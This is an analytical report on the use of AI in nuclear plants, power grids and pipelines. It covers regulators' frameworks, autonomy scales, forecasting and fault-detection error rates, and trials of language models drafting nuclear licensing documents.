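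Staff at a nuclear plant write a report whenever they find something wrong, from a failed lamp to a leaking pipe, and someone has to judge how serious it is. According to the IAEA, several plants already use AI to help sort these reports. Suppose staff write 10,000 reports a year and 100 of them describe something serious. A program that labelled every report minor would be 99 percent accurate but would miss all 100 serious ones. A far better program that caught 95 of them would still miss five, so a plant should check how many serious reports a tool misses before it looks at overall accuracy.

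Inspectors use ultrasound to look for cracks in welds, and most of the data they collect show no flaw. AI tools can mark the data that deserve a closer look. Developers have tested some of these tools in field trials, including tools for welds between different metals and for the openings in a reactor vessel's lid. The inspector still makes the final decision but may review only the marked data, so a crack that the tool misses could go undetected until the next inspection. The IAEA suggests that AI could allow longer intervals between inspections, which would give a missed crack more time to grow.

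AI can also check the sensors that maintenance tools, such as the pump monitor described earlier, depend on. Engineers tried this on the cooling system of an Egyptian research reactor, with one neural network for each sensor. Each network estimates what its sensor should show. If the real reading differs too much from the estimate, the system treats the sensor as faulty and shows operators the estimate instead. This works well when the sensor is broken, but it could also hide a real problem. If a blocked channel heats the water and the sensor correctly shows 52°C while the network estimates 41°C, the system would replace an accurate warning with a falsely reassuring number. A safer design would show operators both figures.

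Nuclear plants regularly use some AI tools to analyze the core and fuel. In a boiling water reactor, steam goes straight from the reactor to the turbine, and too many water droplets in the steam can damage the turbine and expose workers to more radiation. Operators now use a model to predict this "moisture carryover" when they plan which fuel to load. Another model predicts the errors in conventional software's estimates of the core's reactivity and its margin to the thermal limits, which keep the fuel from overheating. If the software overestimates that margin, the plant may have to reduce power partway through the operating cycle. The developers of the moisture model warned that nuclear datasets are small. For example, a reactor that refuels every 18 months provides only 20 fuel loadings in 30 years.

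Tools that advise operators are at an earlier stage. The IAEA describes one designed to help a crew notice faults sooner than conventional displays would. Researchers tried it on a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room, and assessed the crew's performance positively. The IAEA's summary does not include the number of crews or their error rates. Other systems group alarms so that a crew does not face hundreds at once. Incorrect grouping may hide the alarm that matters, so the IAEA stresses that operators need to be able to open the full list.

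Automatic control by AI is the furthest from routine use. Reactors have long shut themselves down automatically, but they do so by fixed rules that insert the control rods when a measurement passes a limit. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC call this automation and reserve "autonomy" for systems that can respond to situations nobody anticipated or programmed them to handle. Idaho National Laboratory presented work on the autonomous operation of advanced reactors at the NRC's September 2025 workshop. An error by such a system could change the reactor's power or temperature before anyone checked the decision.

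### Faults outside the training data

A diagnostic tool is most valuable when something unusual happens, which is also when its training data are least likely to help. Suppose a tool has learned to identify ten kinds of fault from a simulator. It correctly names the fault in 980 of 1,000 new simulations of those ten faults, so its supplier advertises 98 percent accuracy. Engineers then run 100 simulations of an eleventh fault. If the tool can only choose from its list of ten, it gets all 100 wrong, but its overall accuracy of 89 percent (980 out of 1,100) hides this failure.

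The tool would do better if it could answer "unknown", but engineers would then have to measure two more error rates: how often it mistakes a new fault for a familiar one, and how often it answers "unknown" to a fault it should recognise. The first error could send a crew to the wrong procedure. The second wastes time, and if it happens often, the crew may stop consulting the tool.

New reactor designs make this harder because they have no operating history. The IAEA suggests training models on physics simulations, synthetic data or adapted records from older plants. These are reasonable ways to start, but testing a tool on the same simulator used to train it cannot reveal the simulator's own errors.

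The NRC has begun to work through such questions before a real application requires it to. It has carried out a paper-based "tabletop" project with Argonne and Sandia national laboratories on the safety analysis of machine learning that monitors equipment condition. The team presented a draft report in March 2026. Such an exercise can show which evidence reviewers would ask for, but it cannot provide the error rates.

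### Sorting tools by consequence and autonomy

In their 2024 paper, the Canadian, British and American regulators sort AI systems into four regions by how much a failure would matter for safety or security and how much the system does without a person. The examples in the first row below are illustrative, and those in the second come from the regulators.

| | People make the decisions, with help from AI | AI makes the decisions, with little or no human intervention |
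|---|---|---|
| Failure has minimal or no effect on safety or security | Region 1: a search tool for office records | Region 2: a program that orders routine spare parts |
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region 3: a tool that helps design or maintain safety systems | Region 4: control and protection algorithms that use AI |

For tools in region 3, someone has time to check the output before acting on it. The regulators still call for a robust check of every output, because an unnoticed error could significantly affect safety. In region 4, a check may be possible in theory but take too long. The plant then needs either an AI system that works properly or a sturdier system that can cope when the AI does not.

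A tool's region depends on how it is used as well as on its software. The same search engine belongs in region 1 when an engineer looks up an old invoice and in region 3 when the engineer looks up the correct setting for an emergency valve. A utility that classified the search engine only once, at purchase, would miss this difference.

The horizontal axis follows the scale of AI and autonomy in the NRC's 2023 strategic plan. The NRC calls the levels "notional", and they are a starting point for discussion, not a licensing rule.

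| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 0 | People, without AI |
| 1 | People, with assistance from AI |
| 2 | People, with AI as a closer partner in the decision |
| 3 | A machine, under human supervision |
| 4 | A machine, without human intervention |

Levels 1 and 2 correspond to the left column of the regulators' chart, and levels 3 and 4 to the right. The IAEA points out that people can still intervene at the top level of an older NRC scale for automation, but not at level 4 of the AI scale. A supplier that describes its product as "fully autonomous" should therefore explain which scale it is using. The AI scale also does not account for consequences, so a program that orders light bulbs without human approval could be at level 4, while a tool that advises a crew during an accident could be at level 1.

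### Simple designs, boundaries and modules

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC advise plants to use the simplest technology that does the job, because engineers can analyse its failures more completely, and sometimes this means not using AI. The regulators also recognise that AI reduces risk in some cases. For example, if a robot takes over work in a glovebox (a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material), the lower radiation dose to workers may justify a small chance that the robot damages the box.

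When a plant uses AI, the regulators want clear boundaries around it, with conventional equipment limiting both its inputs and its outputs. Suppose a tool adjusts the flow of cooling water, and engineers have shown that any flow between 80 and 100 percent is safe at the reactor's current power. A simple controller could reject every instruction outside that range. The engineers would also have to check how quickly the tool could change the flow, because switching between 80 and 100 percent every few seconds would wear out the valve even though the flow stayed within the range.

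The regulators also favour dividing an AI system into modules, each with one defined function. If one module reads gauges from camera images, a second predicts pump wear and a third writes the maintenance advice, engineers can test each one and trace a bad recommendation to its source. With one large model, they might know only that the advice was wrong. But a module that works in one place may not work in another. The regulators give the example of a camera system that detects fire in an ordinary building. A plant might want to reuse it in a room full of safety equipment, where conditions may differ from its training data.

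Modules also need testing together. In the maintenance example, the gauge reader might be accurate to within 2 percent, which is excellent for a person reading a chart, but the wear predictor reacts to changes of 1 percent. Reading errors could then trigger false wear predictions and send crews to healthy pumps, even if each module had passed its own test.

The regulators say that their paper is neither a set of requirements nor guidance, and that approval by one of them does not oblige the others to accept a similar use. Following every recommendation does not guarantee a company permission in any of the three countries.

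### What an owner has to show before AI performs a safety function

The United States has no separate licence for AI. In June 2023 the NRC began to study whether its existing rules could cover the technology, and it published the results in October 2024. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Southwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation, wrote the study. The NRC says the study covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and found the framework "generally sufficient", though more guidance might help in some areas.

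According to the joint paper that the NRC had signed with Canada and Britain a month earlier, standards for designing and justifying nuclear AI do not yet provide sufficient assurance where the consequences of failure are high. The two findings are compatible because American rules specify what an owner must prove about a safety system, whether or not it contains AI, but engineers have no accepted way to prove some of this for a neural network.

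Suppose an owner wants AI to decide when to shut down a reactor. Under the rules and standards for conventional digital systems, the owner would have to do at least the following:

- obtain a licence amendment, because such a change would almost certainly fail the 50.59 test for changes without prior approval
- show that no single failure can prevent the shutdown and that the separate measuring channels are independent
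- show that engineers specified, built and verified the software to nuclear standards such as IEEE 7-4.3.2
- show that the plant remains safe if one software fault affects every channel
- protect the system from cyberattack
- show that operators can recognise a failure and take over.

A typical protection system has four channels that measure the reactor separately, and it shuts the reactor down if any two of them signal a shutdown. One broken channel therefore cannot prevent a shutdown. But if the same neural network runs in all four channels, a situation that causes an error in one will probably cause errors in the others, and four channels would then protect the reactor little better than one. Using four different networks would help, unless their developers trained them all on the same data.

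AI is also difficult to verify, because engineers normally check software against a written specification, and a trained network contains no line of code that corresponds to "shut down if pressure exceeds this limit". Since there is no accepted failure rate for the AI either, the three regulators conclude that using AI would be very challenging to justify where the consequences are severe enough. For now, an owner's most realistic option is to leave the safety function to conventional equipment and show that the AI cannot interfere with it.

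For a tool that helps operators make decisions, the regulators outline a less demanding route. The owner would identify the existing standards for control rooms, software and safety classification, check where they do not fit the AI, and add protections for each gap. For example, if the standards were written for systems whose logic operators can memorise, the owner might add a conventional display that shows the readings behind each recommendation. The regulators do not expect agreed nuclear standards for AI in the near future, so owners will have to repeat this process for each tool.

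In Britain, operators make this argument in a safety case, which must show that they have reduced risks as far as reasonably practicable. ONR and the Environment Agency tested how such an argument might work for AI in a "regulatory sandbox", where developers and regulators discuss a proposed use before anyone seeks permission for it. Their pilot, reported in 2023, covered robots in confined, hazardous spaces and the analysis of the structural condition of plant components. A developer can learn in a sandbox that its evidence is inadequate before spending years on the product. But regulators who help shape a proposal may later find it harder to reject, so it would be sensible for different staff to make the final decision.

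In 2023 the NRC expected licence applications involving AI within a few years and issued a plan to prepare its staff to review them, according to Nuclear News' *NRC issues strategic plan for reviewing AI in nuclear applications* (2023). Its September 2025 plan, Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, concentrates on the agency's own use of AI, covering its data, computers, workforce and governance. Work on AI at power plants has continued through the tabletop project, a working group on gaps in the rules, and an NRC workshop in September 2026.

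### Licensing documents written by AI

An AI tool can also affect a plant before anyone builds it. To get permission, a developer must submit thousands of pages that describe the reactor, its possible accidents and the limits that keep it safe. DOE's laboratories and several companies now use language models to draft parts of these pages. In the regulators' chart, such a tool belongs in region 3. People have time to check its work, but an error they miss becomes part of the argument that the plant is safe.

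Idaho National Laboratory tested this in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu et al., 2026). The team used a Microsoft tool to draft one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis for a real test facility housing a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The tool divides design documents into passages, retrieves those that seem relevant and gives them to a language model, GPT-4o, which writes the text. The team then gave two newer chatbots the same prompt for the section on major structures and scored the results from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

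| | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical meaning | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability to sources | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The Microsoft tool misstated the limit on leakage from the containment building. The design document sets the limit at 5,500 cubic centimetres a second at a given pressure, but the draft gave it as 10,500, a figure that appeared in none of the sources. If this error had reached the approved analysis and a later test had measured a leak of 9,000, the building would have passed despite leaking 64 percent more than its design allowed. If the accident calculations still assumed 5,500, they would have underestimated the release of radioactive material by a similar proportion. A reviewer might not notice the error, because 10,500 looks as plausible as 5,500.

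ChatGPT gave the correct leak rate but omitted the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down. Such an omission can be harder to find than a wrong number because a reviewer has nothing on the page to compare with the source. Checking the text against a list of required subjects would reveal the omission.

Omissions can also depend on settings that a safety analyst may never see. The Microsoft tool normally lets neighbouring passages overlap, so that a sentence at the boundary keeps its context. When the team removed the overlap, the draft described the reactor building well but did not reliably cover the cooling structures. When the team allowed only one passage from each document, the draft became generic, with few specific facts. Under another setting, the tool left placeholders instead of dimensions. These results show that a software administrator can alter the contents of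 a safety document by changing a setting, but they do not show which settings are best, because the team studied only one section and judged the patterns by eye.

Sinha Roy and colleagues attribute the Microsoft tool's low scores mainly to its older model. The laboratory ran the tool in a secure government cloud, which at the time offered no newer generation of model. Security and accuracy conflicted here too, because the protected system produced the less accurate draft. The laboratory planned to move to GPT-5.1, which may well eliminate the error with the leak rate. But Claude's perfect scores come from a single section, which is far too little evidence to trust it with a whole application.

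Despite these problems, expert reviewers considered the chapter an acceptable first draft. The team expects such tools to cut the work of preparing one by about half, but has not measured this saving across several projects. The laboratory had reasons to hope for a good result. It has a partnership with Microsoft, and NRIC's white paper on the project, *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026), presents conventional methods as barriers to the rapid deployment of reactors. The team deserves credit for publishing the leak-rate error anyway.

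DOE makes larger claims for Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar. Gordian used safety documents for the same generic type of reactor to produce a 208-page chapter of an NRC licence application in about a day. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), DOE estimates that a team would normally need four to six weeks, and an expert who reviewed the chapter considered it comparable to a first version. This comparison excludes the time needed to check the chapter. If a careful reviewer can check 15 pages a day against their sources, 208 pages would take about 14 working days, which would make the total saving much smaller.

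ExecutiveGov reports DOE's claim that Gordian uses engineering and physics models so that its outputs are "computed and verified rather than inferred". Yet the trial found that the tool had trouble distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally runs between 700 and 750°C and must never exceed 800°C. Both 750 and 800 appear in the source documents, and a tool can copy and cite either number correctly. If it presents 800 as the top of the normal range, a plant that follows the document could run with no safety margin. Checking that 800 appears in the source would not reveal the error, because the tool copied the number correctly but mislabeled it.

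Gordian's designers try to control such errors with expert-written instructions for each step, which require the tool to cite its sources and check its own work. DOE says Gordian can also find missing or inconsistent information that human reviewers might miss even after several rounds. This is an advantage because people are poor at spotting inconsistencies between distant pages of a long document. But a citation shows only where a statement came from. If one AI tool wrote the wrong leak rate into a DOE safety analysis and another converted that analysis into an NRC application, the second tool would repeat the error and correctly cite the analysis as its source.

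### The call for a ban

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, wants the federal government to ban generative AI from nuclear permitting wherever safety is at stake. Its *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that language models often produce inaccurate or invented statements and tend to overgeneralise scientific conclusions, and that even tiny errors can weaken nuclear safety limits. The institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, is also worried by DOE presentation slides that she reads as proposing to eliminate human intervention (AI Now Institute's *Atoms for Algorithms*).

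The institute relies partly on tests of how well language models answer short factual questions, which are weak evidence about tools that first retrieve the relevant documents. The Idaho study is stronger evidence for the institute's concern, because it tested a tool of this kind that had access to the correct leak rate and still got it wrong. But the study also shows that people who know the design can find such errors. Whether a ban would make plants safer depends on whether documents drafted with these tools still contain more errors after review than documents that people wrote themselves.

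The AI Now Institute also makes a second argument, which better models would not address. *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) contends that the government is weakening nuclear safety rules to provide power for the AI industry, and compares this with the gradual erosion of safety practices before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. An agency under pressure to issue licences quickly may use AI to shorten the review as well as the drafting. DOE says it wants experts to spend their time refining and checking drafts, but this is a safeguard only if they have enough time and can reject a draft without being blamed for the delay.

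On its public pages about AI, the NRC does not respond to the proposed ban. DOE is seeking a formal working group with the NRC on AI-assisted licensing and plans a tool to record and resolve discrepancies between documents. A ban on all generative AI would rule out even a program that only checks a human draft for contradictions, which seems too restrictive. A narrower rule could require a named engineer to check every safety limit, accident assumption and required protection against the original calculation, whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

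The NRC also needs to consider the risks of its own AI tools. According to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page, AI strengthens its review of complex licence applications, and staff gave a talk in 2025 on using it to review requests to raise a reactor's power. The agency's chief data officer, Basia Sall, described its adoption of AI as "small steps" in FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*. But an applicant and a reviewer who rely on the same commercial model could miss the same errors. Applicants could tell the NRC which model drafted each chapter, and reviewers could then use a different one, or none, for the parts that matter most.

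## AI in electricity grids and fuel networks

Nuclear plant staff who doubt their instruments can shut the reactor down and keep cooling the fuel. Grid operators have no comparable option, because cutting off power is the harm they are trying to prevent. They may also have less time to respond. Although an error in tomorrow's demand forecast takes hours to affect the grid, one in an automatic controller could spread before anyone in the control room has read the first alarm.

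### How a grid stays stable

The large generators on a connected grid run in step, at 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down slightly and the frequency falls. Automatic controls then raise output within seconds. If the frequency keeps falling, relays cut off blocks of customers before generators disconnect to protect themselves, which would make the shortage worse.

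Texas came close to a total blackout in February 2021. A winter storm disabled many generators while demand was high, and the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, more generators would have disconnected. Operators prevented the blackout by cutting power to millions of customers, some of them for days.

Operators prepare for sudden failures with the N-1 rule, under which the grid must survive the loss of any single major element, such as a generator, a line or a transformer. For example, two parallel lines might each carry 600 megawatts (MW) and have a limit of 1,000 MW. Neither is overloaded, but if one failed, the other would have to carry 1,200 MW. The operators must therefore reduce the total to 1,000 MW while both lines are still working.

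A grid can break the N-1 rule, which requires it to keep working after losing any single component, without customers noticing. If an AI tool overstates how much power a line can carry, the error may not cause an outage until some equipment fails. How long people have to find such an error depends mainly on what the tool does.

| Use of AI | How soon an error takes effect | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
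| Demand forecast | Hours to a day | A second forecast, or meter readings during the day |
| Generator schedule | Minutes to a day | A conventional calculation, or an operator |
| Power-flow calculation | Minutes | A full conventional calculation |
| Advice to operators | Minutes | An operator with independent data |
| Automatic control | Seconds | Fixed limits on what the tool can do |
| Fault protection | Less than a second | Backup relays |

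### Forecasts and the days that matter

Forecasting is the most established use. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper by the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning as a way to make forecasts more accurate and advise operators faster. Forecasters usually report accuracy as an average, which can hide the errors that cause blackouts.

A hypothetical grid has 50,000 MW of demand and 3,000 MW of reserve. A demand forecast with an average error of 2 percent is typically off by 1,000 MW, which the reserve easily covers. But if the forecast is too low by 8 percent of demand, or 4,000 MW, on an unusually cold day, the grid is 1,000 MW short even if every generator works.

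The N-1 rule further reduces the margin. If the largest generator produces 1,200 MW, operators have to keep that much in reserve in case it fails. That leaves 1,800 MW for forecast errors, and a forecast that is 3.6 percent too low uses all of it.

Now suppose the operators can choose between two forecasters, and demand is 50,000 MW every day.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on 360 ordinary days | 1.9% | 2.4% |
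| Error on 5 extreme days | 8% | 3.5% |
| Average over the year | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Largest error | 4,000 MW | 1,750 MW |

A buyer who compares averages would choose A, which could leave the grid short on five days a year. B is less accurate on almost every day, but its errors always stay within the 1,800 MW. Average accuracy is the wrong test here because operators need to know how often a forecast is too low by more than the reserve can cover, and on what kind of day. An average also treats errors in both directions alike, although a forecast that is 4,000 MW too low can leave people without power, while one that is too high by the same amount wastes fuel.

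Extreme days are hard to learn from because they are rare and demand on those days changes over time. Many heat pumps switch on electric backup heaters in severe cold, so a town that has replaced its gas boilers may respond to a cold night quite differently than it did in the training data. The rarity of extreme days also makes testing slow. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that B stays within the limit on 99 of 100 extreme days takes about 300 such days without a failure, or 60 years at five a year. Engineers can rerun old storms with today's demand patterns, but they have to guess how today's customers would have behaved.

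Forecast errors also tend to coincide with other failures. During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, several operators in the eastern United States underestimated demand while the cold was disabling generators. The Tennessee Valley Authority and Duke Energy had to impose rolling blackouts. A reserve calculation that treats forecast errors and generator failures as independent would have greatly underestimated the probability of such a day.

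T&D World's *FERC, NERC Review Finds Bulk-Power System Improvements During Winter 2026* (2026) reports that the grid performed better in early 2026 and that regulators found no significant disruptions during Winter Storms Fern and Gianna. They credited better preparation, cold-weather standards and emergency orders from the Secretary of Energy. But NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, said that several problems had brought the system "close to the edge", and the review still listed better demand forecasting as a need. The article gives no error figures and does not separate machine-learned forecasts from others, so it is not evidence that AI caused the improvement.

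### Calculating where the power will flow

A power-flow calculation shows how electricity will divide among the lines, given where it enters and leaves the grid. To apply the N-1 rule, a control room's computers repeat the calculation with each major element removed in turn. With 5,000 elements and one second per calculation, checking every case would take 83 minutes on a single processor. Control rooms shorten this by running many calculations at once and skipping some cases. A trained surrogate model that needs a millisecond per case could finish all 5,000 in five seconds.

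The surrogate's predictions can violate the laws of physics. In a real network, the power flowing into a substation equals the power flowing out, apart from small losses. A model that predicts each line separately might show 500 MW arriving and 490 MW leaving. It might also predict 980 MW on a line with a 1,000 MW limit when the true flow would be 1,030 MW, so an error of about 5 percent would hide an overload.

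Developers can make such violations rarer by penalising them during training. They can also add a final step that moves the model's answer to the nearest one that satisfies the physical equations. This is safer, but it uses up some of the time the surrogate saved. Planned line outages can cause further errors, because they change the flows on many other lines and the training data may include few examples of the network in that configuration.

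A sensible compromise is to use the surrogate to select cases for full calculation. Suppose that 20 of the 5,000 failures would cause an overload, and the surrogate flags 200 cases, including 19 of those 20. The control room now runs 200 calculations instead of 5,000. But nobody checks the case that the surrogate missed. Because the N-1 rule has to hold for every element, the grid is in breach of it even though the surrogate caught 95 percent of the dangerous failures. Running all 5,000 calculations more slowly in the background would find the missed case, but the grid would be exposed to that failure until they finished.

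Scheduling generators is a lower-risk use of AI. The software that decides which generators to run searches an enormous number of combinations, and a trained model can suggest where to start. Conventional software then completes the search and enforces every limit. If the suggestion is bad, the search takes longer or finds a more expensive schedule, but the limits still hold. However, this arrangement cannot correct a bad forecast or an outdated list of available power stations.

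### Fault detection and automatic control

Relays on power lines have to detect a fault and disconnect the line within a fraction of a second. They mostly use fixed rules, which engineers can test one by one, but these rules miss a few faults. When a broken line falls on dry soil, the current may be too small for a relay to distinguish from ordinary demand, and the live wire can start a fire. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a report by IEEE PSRC, an engineering committee on relays, lists neural networks for detecting these "high-impedance" faults among emerging applications.

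Even a tiny error rate is a problem for a tool that makes decisions constantly. If a utility checks 1,000 local lines for fallen wires once a minute, it makes 1.44 million checks a day. A tool that raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks would raise about 14 a day. If it disconnected the line each time, each false alarm would cause a needless power cut, perhaps sometimes at a hospital. If it only alerted a crew, the utility could tolerate the false alarms, but a fallen wire would stay live for longer. The right choice may depend partly on the risk of fire, which is higher in a dry forest in August than in a wet city.

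Emergency control is harder because there is often no time to wait for a person. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has studied controllers that use deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error on a simulated grid. Such a controller might prevent a wider collapse by cutting off a small amount of demand in the right place, while fixed rules may cut off more customers than necessary. But a learned controller could also cut off customers for no reason, or fail to act in an emergency unlike any in its simulations. Engineers can limit both errors by capping how much demand the controller may disconnect and keeping the conventional relays as a backup.

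The N-1 rule can miss failures in shared software because operators normally count only pieces of equipment. If one supplier's AI controlled 200 batteries of 20 MW each, owned by different companies, operators following N-1 would plan for the loss of one battery, or of the line that connects several. But a bad update could cause a common-cause failure, stopping all 200 while they are supplying power. The grid would lose 4,000 MW, more than the whole reserve in the forecasting example. Operators could plan for this by treating shared control software as a single element, but they would first have to find out who uses it.

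### Advice to control-room operators

Language models have reached control rooms more slowly than forecasting tools. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (February 2026), a conference notice promoting a session on AI at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), acknowledged that market-ready applications had so far been limited to easy ones such as chatbots. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes three deployments that were moving from pilot to production in 2026. OATI sells such software, but its account draws on a panel discussion that included CAISO, PNNL and the Electric Power Research Institute. PJM, which runs the largest American grid by demand, was more cautious. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concluded from the company's own trials that the potential was enormous but would not be "fully realized overnight".

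Summarising outage notices is a plausible first use for a language model. Plants and line owners send operators these notices, many in free text, to report equipment that will be out of service. If a model summarises 400 a day and gets 99 percent right, four are wrong. If one of those four describes a major line, the control room's power-flow software may calculate the next day's flows for the wrong network. An engineer who checks only the calculation will miss the error because it is in the software's input.

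A model that recommends actions needs stronger checks. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) has proposed eGridGPT, a language model for control rooms that would work alongside a simulation of the grid. Before an operator sees a recommendation, the simulation can test whether the action would overload a line. But it cannot detect whether the model misinterpreted the operator's question, and if both rely on the same outdated information, the simulation will miss the resulting mistake.

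In August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working, and for more than an hour the operators did not realise that they were no longer receiving alarms. This contributed to a blackout in which lines failed one after another and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. NERC's standards now require control rooms to have a monitor that warns staff when the alarm software fails. But an AI tool that ranks alarms could put an important one at the bottom of the list while still running normally, and the monitor would not detect the mistake. Staff would also need to test the tool regularly on alarms from past emergencies and check its ranking.

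### Manipulated data

Control rooms compare thousands of meter readings with one another and discard those that do not fit. This works well against a broken meter, but researchers have known since at least 2009 that coordinated false readings can sometimes pass such checks because they are consistent with each other. Machine learning adds another weakness, because changes to a model's input that are too small for a person to notice can sometimes cause a large change in its output. A forecasting model that is accurate on unaltered data may therefore be unreliable on data that somebody has altered, and ordinary accuracy tests do not measure this.

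Operators can defend against such manipulation without knowing how an attacker would do it. They can compare the AI forecast with a simple one based on different data, and call an engineer when the two differ by more than, say, 1,000 MW. They can also protect the readings on their way to the control room. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) identifies poor protection of this data as a persistent weakness. Many utilities send measurements and control signals over lines leased from telecommunications companies, often without encryption, and NERC's existing standard on protecting such traffic covers only links between control centres, not those between a power station and a control centre. NERC recommends extending the protection, which would help conventional software as much as AI.

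### Pipelines

Pipelines usually give operators more time. A gas pipeline stores a lot of gas under pressure, so a bad demand forecast may take hours to cause low pressure at the far end. Oil is much less compressible, so a valve that closes too quickly can cause a damaging surge within seconds. Conventional relief valves and pressure limits therefore remain important wherever an AI tool can operate pumps or valves.

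Leak detection is an obvious use for machine learning. An oil pipeline that carries 1,000 cubic metres an hour, with meters accurate to 1 percent, could lose 5 cubic metres an hour, or 120 a day, without a clear difference between the readings at its two ends. A model that detects faint pressure patterns might find the leak earlier. But if the operator retrains the model every month on recent data, the model can learn to classify a slowly growing leak as normal. The operator could keep a fixed set of older data for comparison and continue to send inspection devices through the pipe.

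Gas and electricity networks can also fail together. Gas-fired power stations supply much of the reserve on many grids, and some gas compressors run on electricity. If the gas company and the grid operator rely on the same weather model, they may underestimate demand on the same cold night. The grid operator would then call on gas-fired stations when the gas company has too little gas to supply them. The review of the 2026 winter storms also recommended better coordination between the two industries.

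In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees pipeline security, and the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration oversees pipeline safety. The TSA made cybersecurity rules mandatory for major pipelines after a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021. The attack hit the company's business computers, but the company shut down the pipeline itself for several days as a precaution. A problem with an AI tool that handles only business data could likewise lead an operator to stop the flow of fuel if it loses confidence in the systems around the tool.

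### NERC's operating standards

NERC's operating standards specify results and mostly leave the method to the grid's operators. For example, transmission operators must assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, and those responsible for balancing supply and demand must normally recover from the sudden loss of a large generator within 15 minutes. Operators can use a neural network, conventional software or both, and they don't need NERC's approval before replacing a forecasting tool.

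This approach has worked tolerably well through decades of changing technology, and it keeps the operator responsible even when the software is at fault. It is less effective against rare errors, because a tool like Forecaster A from the example could go several mild winters without causing a violation, and NERC would have no grounds to penalise its owner until the grid ran short of power.

NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations in 2024. It can help operators decide what to ask suppliers, but auditors cannot enforce its advice. AI agents have made such questions more pressing, and the National Academies included agents in the subject of *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System* (2026), a workshop scheduled for October 2026.

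### The gap in the cyber standards

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are mandatory, but whether they cover an AI tool depends partly on how soon its failure or misuse would affect the grid. The central definition covers devices for which this would happen within 15 minutes. That clearly includes a controller that adjusts generators every few seconds, but probably not a day-ahead forecaster, because operators have hours to correct its errors. Yet the forecaster in the earlier example could leave the grid 1,000 MW short, and an intruder who altered it could go unnoticed for those same hours.

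Coverage also depends on size. The standards divide systems into high, medium and low impact, and low-impact systems have far fewer requirements. NERC's roadmap finds that most of the OT that runs the grid now falls outside the high and medium categories, because many small solar, wind and battery sites are replacing large power stations. A 75 MW solar farm would normally be low-impact. Forty of them produce 3,000 MW, and if they share a supplier's AI, one compromise could affect them all. NERC recognises that attackers could combine small compromises in this way, and notes that outside companies not registered with it operate or maintain many of these sites remotely.

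AI is low on NERC's list of priorities. *CIP Roadmap*, a presentation by a NERC manager (Buchanan, 2026), reports an industry survey that ranked attacks on AI tools 18th out of 21 security risks. Supply-chain compromise came first. None of NERC's recommended changes to standards is specifically about AI. The ranking deserves some caution because the survey had only 88 responses, the scores were close together, and 43 responses showed fatigue with the number of risks. NERC's own scoring also counts historical precedent towards likelihood, which tends to give familiar threats higher scores than new ones.

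NERC's priorities are defensible. An intruder with a stolen password can alter an AI tool, the data it reads or the equipment it advises on, so requiring multi-factor authentication protects all three. NERC also warns that advanced monitoring produces many ambiguous alerts when a utility does not know what equipment it owns, so a small utility should probably complete its inventory before it buys an AI system to monitor its network. NERC's list is weak because it covers only security. It excludes failures that involve no attacker, such as an AI forecasting tool failing in extreme cold, and the operating standards do not specifically address that failure either.

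Many AI tools run in a supplier's cloud, which fits poorly with standards written for equipment that a utility owns and can physically secure. NERC has raised its project on cloud services from medium to high priority. According to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), NERC is exploring a parallel "100-series" of CIP standards that would be more flexible and better suited to the cloud and to outside suppliers. This flexibility would make it easier for utilities to use AI, but it would also give them more responsibility for proving that a supplier's controls work, and a small utility may have to rely on the supplier's assurances.

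FERC has approved several changes to the CIP standards but has not written rules specifically for AI in grid operations. T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid* reports on two final rules from March 2026. One approves 11 updated standards that let utilities use virtualization, which means running several simulated computers on one machine. The other strengthens password protection for remote users of low-impact systems and requires utilities to detect intrusions there. Both could make an AI tool harder to attack, but neither requires utilities to check that its output is correct. FERC's November 2026 guidance addresses AI directly, but it concerns energy trading.

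### Guidance from CISA and its partners

In December 2025, CISA and its partners published guidance on AI in operational technology (OT). Under its four principles, owners should understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use in OT is justified, set up governance and continuous testing, and build in human oversight and plans for failure. The guidance also warns that AI can lead to safety processes being bypassed.

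For the forecaster, the second principle might lead a utility to ask whether AI outperforms its existing method on extreme days. The third would require it to repeat the comparison every season, and the fourth to keep the old method ready for use. These steps are worthwhile, and a utility could start on them without waiting for a new law. But the guidance is voluntary and lets the owner decide how much error is acceptable. Two neighbouring utilities could both follow it and accept very different risks, even though a failure at one can black out the other.

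### The EU AI Act

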